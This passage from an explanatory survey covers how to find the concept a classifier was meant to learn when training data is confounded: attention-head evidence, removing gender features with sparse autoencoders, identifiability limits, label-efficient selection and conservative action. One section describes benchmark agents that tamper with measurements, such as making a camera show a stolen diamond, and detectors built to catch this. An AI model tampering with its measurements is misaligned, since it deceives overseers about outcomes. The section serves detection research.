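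Li and colleagues then examined the networks' *attention heads*, the parts that determine how much weight a transformer gives to each position in its input. In some networks, a head treated positions differently depending on whether closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones up to that point. They looked for this pattern only on ordinary strings. Networks with the pattern usually followed the nested rule on the diverging strings, so the internals provided evidence of the learned concept before the networks had processed any diverging strings.

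To find out what the pattern predicted, however, the researchers first had to measure the behavior of many similar networks on diverging strings. Scimeca and colleagues' finding that networks prefer color is useful for the same reason, but the attention pattern can also distinguish between networks trained on the same data with the same general method.

The pattern also didn't reliably show how the heads affected the network's choice of rule. When the researchers forced every head to attend equally to all positions, networks with one type of head followed the nested rule less often, as expected. Networks with another type followed it more often, so those heads had been making the network less likely to follow the rule, even though their presence predicted that it would. On ordinary, confounded strings, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so someone who tested it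 only on those strings would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used internal features to diagnose and repair a confounded classifier. They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters, and trained it on short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so profession and gender were perfectly confounded.

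Single units in a language model rarely correspond to anything a person would recognize. The researchers therefore used *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activations = *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + a constant + an error.

Each direction **v** is a feature, and its coefficient *f* is the strength of that feature on the current input. Most coefficients are zero at any one time. The method, called SHIFT, then has four steps:

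1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance on the confounded biographies would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
2. Read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, along with the words whose probabilities change most without it, and judge whether the feature is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
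4. If desired, train the edited classifier further on the same confounded biographies.

They tested the resulting classifiers on biographies of equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The last column gives the share of diverging biographies on which each classifier follows profession. On this test set, that share equals the classifier's accuracy on profession minus its accuracy on gender, plus 50 percentage points.

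| Classifier | Accuracy, profession | Accuracy, gender | Worst group | Follows profession when the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Trained on the balanced set with correct labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

The original classifier mostly followed gender. Removing the features made it mostly follow profession, without any labeled biographies of male nurses or female professors, and retraining brought it close to a classifier trained on such examples. Human judgment compared well with gender labels as a way to choose the features. When Marks and colleagues instead removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, accuracy on profession was the same, but worst-group accuracy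 was only 62.9%. The method needed the dictionary because almost none of the individual units were interpretable, and removing 55 units chosen with the balanced set gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.5%.

The experiment provides evidence for all three claims. The autoencoders found the features in the activations, step 1 estimated their effect on the output, and step 2 supplied the names. The passages in step 2 came from The Pile, a large collection of general text that includes many descriptions of women who are not nurses. A feature that responds to "she" in all sorts of passages is easy to recognize as a gender feature. So the naming relied on inputs in which gender and profession vary separately, but those inputs didn't have to be biographies or have labels. The classifier's outputs on such passages would have been hard to interpret, since most describe neither a professor nor a nurse.

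Besides unlabeled text, the method needed the confounded labels, a set of trained autoencoders and human judgments of 67 features. The researchers made those judgments knowing that gender was the shortcut, because they had created the confounding themselves. The test therefore doesn't show how well someone without that knowledge would do, and it covers only one small model and one pair of professions. The autoencoders also leave out between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, which could contain an unidentified shortcut.

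The researchers also had to know what the classifier was for to decide that a feature was irrelevant. Someone who wanted to predict gender could have kept the features the researchers removed and deleted the ones about nursing.

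## Which concept was intended, and what settles it

Marks and colleagues already knew that they wanted their classifier to predict profession when they removed gender from it. They could not have learned this from the biographies, in which gender and profession were confounded. Question (c), which concept people intended, can therefore remain unanswered even after someone has worked out exactly what a classifier computes.

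### Why more unlabeled data cannot help

Suppose the candidates *C*₁ and *C*₂ agree on every input that the training distribution produces. Then no part of the evidence depends on which of them people intended:

1. The training inputs come from the training distribution in either case.
2. The training labels are the same, because *C*₁ and *C*₂ give the same label to every training input.
3. The deployment inputs come from the deployment distribution in either case.
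4. The training procedure computes the classifier from these data and some random numbers, so its weights, activations and outputs don't depend on the intention either.

All of this evidence is equally probable under both intentions, so it doesn't change the odds between them, even if the candidates differ on half of the deployment inputs. That much difference would be more than enough to answer question (b).

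The proof assumes that the intended concept doesn't affect how people collect the pictures or name the labels, but in practice it often does. An ornithologist might crop each picture closely around the bird, and a label that reads "waterbird" is better evidence of the intended concept than one that reads "1". Using such clues requires knowledge of people and language that the pictures and label codes don't contain.

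Alavi proves a version that also covers imperfect confounding. Each input has two features, and each feature matches the label with probability above one half. In one causal model, the bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut, while in the other the roles are reversed. Both models produce the same distribution of inputs and labels.

In pictures of ducks in forests and sparrows on lakes, which appear in equal numbers, the core feature gives the right label and the shortcut gives the wrong one. The ducks are labeled "waterbird" and the sparrows "landbird" if the bird is the core feature, and the labels are reversed if the background is. Each prediction is therefore correct under exactly one of the two models, so a classifier's accuracies under the two models add up to 1. A network that scores 90% if people wanted the bird scores 10% if they wanted the background, and no network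 can exceed 50% on both. Alavi calls this a folklore result and notes that it underlies 2022 work by Lin and colleagues.

### Labels on diverging inputs

The most direct way to choose between the candidates is to ask someone who knows the intended concept to label an input on which the candidates disagree. If the labels are correct, each one eliminates at least one candidate, so *K* candidates need at most *K* − 1 labels. If the labels are binary, *m* of them can distinguish at most 2^*m* candidates, so the worst case requires at least log₂ *K* labels.

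Identifying the intended concept among the four bird candidates takes only the minimum of two labels, one for a sparrow on a lake and one for a mallard in bamboo. Ten candidates can take the maximum of nine labels. Suppose there are nine kinds of landscape. One candidate always labels by the bird, and each of the other nine does the same except in one landscape, different for each, where it reverses the label. If people intended "bird", each label rules out only one rival, so it takes nine labels to be sure.

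People also make mistakes. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, and each label on a diverging input has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. One label then identifies the intended concept with 90% confidence. A majority of three is right 97% of the time, and a majority of five 99% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard general-purpose bound, guarantees 95% only with ten labels, but an exact calculation shows that three are enough. If the labelers are in a hurry and tend to judge ducks in forests by the trees, their errors are no longer independent, and collecting more labels may only make the wrong answer look more certain.

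Labels on randomly chosen inputs are less efficient, because many of those inputs are ordinary. Lee and colleagues prove that, to choose the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough to have

*m* = 2 (ln 2*N* − ln *δ*) / *Δ*²

random labels, where *Δ* is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. In the bird data, heads that follow the bird and the background perfectly have *Δ* = 0.5, so 36 labels guarantee 95% confidence. With 100 heads and the same gap, the number rises only to 67. But with two heads and a gap of 0.1, it is 877. The bound is loose for perfect heads, since five random pictures already include a diverging one 97% of the time.

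For DivDis, Lee and colleagues instead request labels for the unlabeled inputs on which the heads' predictions differ most. On the images that pair a digit with a vehicle, one label chosen this way was enough to find the better head, while random selection took about 32 labels.

They also compared DivDis with two ways of fine-tuning a standard network on the fully confounded bird and celebrity pictures. One added labeled pictures of the unusual combinations to the training set, and the other retrained only the final layer on a set balanced across combinations. DivDis with four labels had better worst-group accuracy than either method with 128. Most of this advantage probably comes from the unlabeled pictures, which had already helped reduce the choice to two heads. The four labels were needed only to choose between those heads, while fine-tuning had to learn a concept from its labels.

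On chest X-rays, the benefit was smaller. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels to choose a head for detecting collapsed lungs. For patients without a drain, the head's AUC was 0.737, compared with 0.717 for a standard network. For patients with a drain, the two were about equal, at 0.902 and 0.904. Labels are also more expensive for X-rays, since each one is a diagnosis.

A person can sometimes choose a head without labeling any deployment input. Lee and colleagues made attribution maps for two heads on a single training image. One head's map highlighted the digit, and the other head's map highlighted the vehicle. Someone who wanted a vehicle classifier could choose from those maps alone. This works only if the maps are reliable, and Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments suggest that they often aren't.

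### Why asking about uncertain inputs can fail

In *active learning*, an algorithm chooses which inputs people should label, usually those on which the current classifier is least certain. But a network that classifies birds by the background can be confidently wrong about a duck in a forest, so ranking by uncertainty would leave that picture near the bottom of the list. Ranking pictures by how much this network disagrees with one that classifies by the bird itself would move the duck near the top.

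In the two-feature example from *Active Learning of Robust Models*, the regions where the classifier is confident and wrong lie far from its boundary. A method that queries points near the boundary gets no labels from those regions and instead labels points that the classifier already mostly gets right.

The paper's remedy is to score whole sources of data, such as cameras or regions, by the classifier's average uncertainty on them. People then label inputs from the highest-scoring sources. Averaging reduces the effect of any one overconfident prediction, and a source with unfamiliar combinations should still score high. Taking equal numbers from every source would not work as well because sources can overlap. In the paper's example, bird pictures from Portugal and Spain may show a similar mix of species and settings, while pictures from Iceland show a different one. The method improved worst-group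 accuracy over standard active learning, but it can help only if some source contains exceptions to the usual pairing.

### Labeled data from several environments

Comparing labeled data from different places, or *environments*, can also show which concept was intended. Suppose the bird matches the label 99% of the time at two lakes, while the background matches it 95% of the time at one lake and 70% at the other. Alavi's two causal models would be indistinguishable with data from only one lake, but with data from both, an observer can conclude that the bird is the intended feature, assuming the intended feature has the same relation to the label everywhere. The labeled data must include some examples where a feature and the label don't match, because if both features matched every label at both lakes, comparing the lakes wouldn't distinguish them.

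The environments also have to differ in the right way. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* analyzes a linear model in which the label is a number and, in environment *e*,

shortcut features = *μₑ* × label + noise.

Only *μₑ* can differ between environments. If it is the same in all of them, their distributions are identical, so collecting data from another environment is equivalent to collecting more from the first. The paper concludes that the intended features then cannot be identified at any sample size.

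When the environments do differ, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to 1/*γ*² under the paper's assumptions, where *γ* measures how much the shortcuts vary between environments. Halving *γ* quadruples the number of examples needed. The paper's general condition for identifying the intended features also requires at least one more environment than there are shortcut dimensions. Ten shortcut dimensions would require at least eleven environments, though fewer can be enough if the shortcuts vary in a simpler way.

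In an experiment with colored digits, the researchers varied how much the relation between color and label differed across environments. They tested invariant risk minimization, a training method that looks for features with a stable relation to the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 61% when the environments were alike and 84% when they differed strongly. But ordinary training improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%. When the environments differed strongly, color usually pointed to the wrong label in at least one of them, which would make color less useful to any learner.

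The assumption that the intended feature is the stable one can also be wrong. If every hospital inserts drains in the same share of patients with collapsed lungs, the drain is as stable a feature across hospitals as the collapsed lung. Data from more such hospitals would not help show whether a radiologist wants the classifier to detect the drain or the collapsed lung.

### Assumptions that link inputs to labels

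Some methods combine unlabeled inputs with an assumption about how classes are arranged. Daniels and colleagues, for example, assume that concept boundaries lie in sparse regions, so they train ACE with a loss that pushes the heads' boundaries away from dense clusters.

The assumption that a concept's boundary runs through gaps in the data may not settle which of several sensible concepts was intended. If the four combinations of bird and background form four clusters, the boundaries of "bird" and "background" both run through the gaps between them. The assumption also fails for concepts that divide a continuous range. A classifier that decides whether people in photographs are over 18 needs a boundary between 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds, but the data has no gap there. A new camera's blue tint could also create two well-separated clusters that have nothing to do with the intended labels.

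Pseudo-labeling, which trains a network further on its own predicted labels, relies on a similar assumption. Lee and colleagues report that it reached only 67.7% accuracy on lymph-node images from a new hospital, compared with 90.4% for DivDis. One possible reason is that these images moved across the network's original boundary as a group, so the network mislabeled many of them with high confidence and then trained on those errors.

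Another assumption is that each class keeps a fixed appearance and only the proportions of the classes change. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, describe this assumption, known as *label shift*. For the bird pictures, it means that

deployment distribution = *π* × (training pictures labeled "waterbird") + (1 − *π*) × (training pictures labeled "landbird"),

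where *π* is the new share of waterbirds. The unlabeled pictures can then reveal *π*, because the two appearances are already known. But if training was fully confounded, neither appearance includes a duck in a forest, so no mixture of them does either. A single diverging picture in deployment shows that the assumption is false. If there are none, the assumption may hold, but the deployment pictures then give nobody a reason to choose between "bird" and "background".

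Lang and Liu consider label shift too strict for some uses. Their example is COVID-19, after which patients with the same known disease could have a different pattern of symptoms. They propose a looser version in which an input's probability within each class may change by a factor *h*(*x*) that is the same for every class. They prove that, under some further conditions, labeled training data and unlabeled deployment inputs are enough to identify the joint distribution of inputs and labels in deployment. This doesn't help with the confounded birds, because a duck in a forest had probability zero in both classes, and multiplying by *h*(*x*) leaves it at zero.

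### When the direction of disagreement is known

Sometimes people know in advance which label is correct under the intended concept wherever the candidates diverge, so nobody has to label those inputs. Suppose they know that the intended concept is stricter than its rival, meaning that every input that is a "yes" under the intended concept is also a "yes" under the rival. Then every input on which the two diverge must be a "no" under the intended concept. In the bird data, someone who knew that the intended concept was the stricter of "both" and "background" could choose "both".

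Daniels and colleagues applied this to *measurement tampering*, as when an AI system makes a camera show a diamond that a thief has taken. A model trains on trusted cases, where the measurements are always accurate, so "the measurements are good" and "the outcome is good" have the same labels. In the untrusted cases, an agent may have tampered with the measurements. The benchmark's agents never tamper when the outcome is good, so the two concepts can disagree only when the measurements are good and the outcome is bad. The researchers therefore trained ACE's heads to disagree only in this direction, which also determined which head was intended.

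They tested ACE with a mix-rate bound of 0.1 and DivDis on two datasets from the benchmark. One is about a diamond in a vault, and the other consists of generated stories. The score was the AUC for distinguishing real good outcomes from faked ones, averaged over eight runs:

- Probing for evidence of tampering, the best existing method, scored 0.985 on the diamond data and 0.961 on the stories.
- ACE came within 0.01 of the probing method on the diamond data and was clearly better than the baseline methods on the stories.
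- DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

ACE and DivDis used less information than the probing method. Each case has several measurements, and a failed attempt at tampering can leave them inconsistent. The two disagreement methods didn't use these inconsistencies and treated the untrusted cases as unlabeled, so they might be more useful against an agent that never leaves any. The comparison isn't entirely settled, because the probing scores were higher than the 0.95 and 0.86 in the original benchmark paper, and Daniels and colleagues don't know exactly why. They also note that the untrusted cases were harder overall, which could make heads disagree even when the measurements were accurate.

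The known direction depends on facts about the agent and the sensors. If a camera sometimes breaks and shows an empty vault while the diamond is still there, the outcome is good but the measurement is bad, so the rule "say no whenever they disagree" gives the wrong answer. If the agent tampers as a precaution even when the diamond is safe, the outcome is good despite the tampering, and a head that had learned to detect tampering would be wrong about those cases.

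### Asking people or acting conservatively

A system that has found several candidate concepts can ask which one was intended. In an example from the website Arbital's discussion of "inductive ambiguity", a learner's training pictures fit several categories: tanks or no tanks, cloudy or sunny days, bright or dim pictures. A person in that position might describe the difference in words and ask which category was meant, or produce new pictures that separate the possibilities. An answer in words can settle how to classify a whole group of inputs at once.

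Armstrong accepts asking for current systems but told Filan that it is a "practical stopgap" that will not ultimately work for much more capable ones. He also thinks it is harder to get the right concept among the candidates than to choose it afterward, so most of the work is already done if a system is unsure whether people want happy humans or videos of happy humans.

The other option is to act in a way that is acceptable under every candidate. For example, suppose that missing a collapsed lung is ten times as bad as an unnecessary check. If one candidate detects a collapse and another doesn't, a hospital can have a doctor check the patient without knowing which candidate is right. This adds work, which grows with the mix rate. At a mix rate of 0.5, the doctor would have to review half of the X-rays.

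For more general goals, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of an outcome's values under the different candidates. The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number, so the sum penalizes any outcome that is almost worthless under one candidate, however good it is under the others. A compromise can then score well, as it did when the CoinRun agent could pick up the coin on its way to the right.

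Filan objected that some candidates leave no room for compromise. Under one candidate, for example, Filan might always want a high bank balance, while under another, Filan wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterward. Past that length, the two candidates rank balances in opposite order. Armstrong agreed that conservative combination works badly for directly opposed values and called it a placeholder for a fuller method. In the bank balance example, Armstrong would discount the sudden reversal because nothing else about people's preferences suggests that they reverse this way, and most people would reject the reversal if asked.

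Favoring the more natural concept is much like preferring "green" to "grue", and it may be good evidence about what people want. But it doesn't help when both candidates are natural, as "bird" and "background" are. Whenever these two give a picture opposite labels, a conservative classifier has to refer it to a person.

The person may not have an answer either. Armstrong told Filan that the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives is undefined for people who have not worked it out, and that several answers are possible. Even ordinary concepts can be refined in more than one reasonable way. "Temperature" once covered both how hot something feels and what is now a precisely defined physical quantity, and Armstrong considers both direct descendants of the old concept.

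The intended concept may cover only some of the inputs. People can label the familiar ones consistently, but on a new one they may disagree with each other or change their answer when someone rephrases the question. If their labels are split evenly, collecting more will not produce a majority anyone can trust. Someone has to decide how to treat the new inputs, and labels collected afterward reflect that decision, which may differ from what people had in mind when they labeled the training data.
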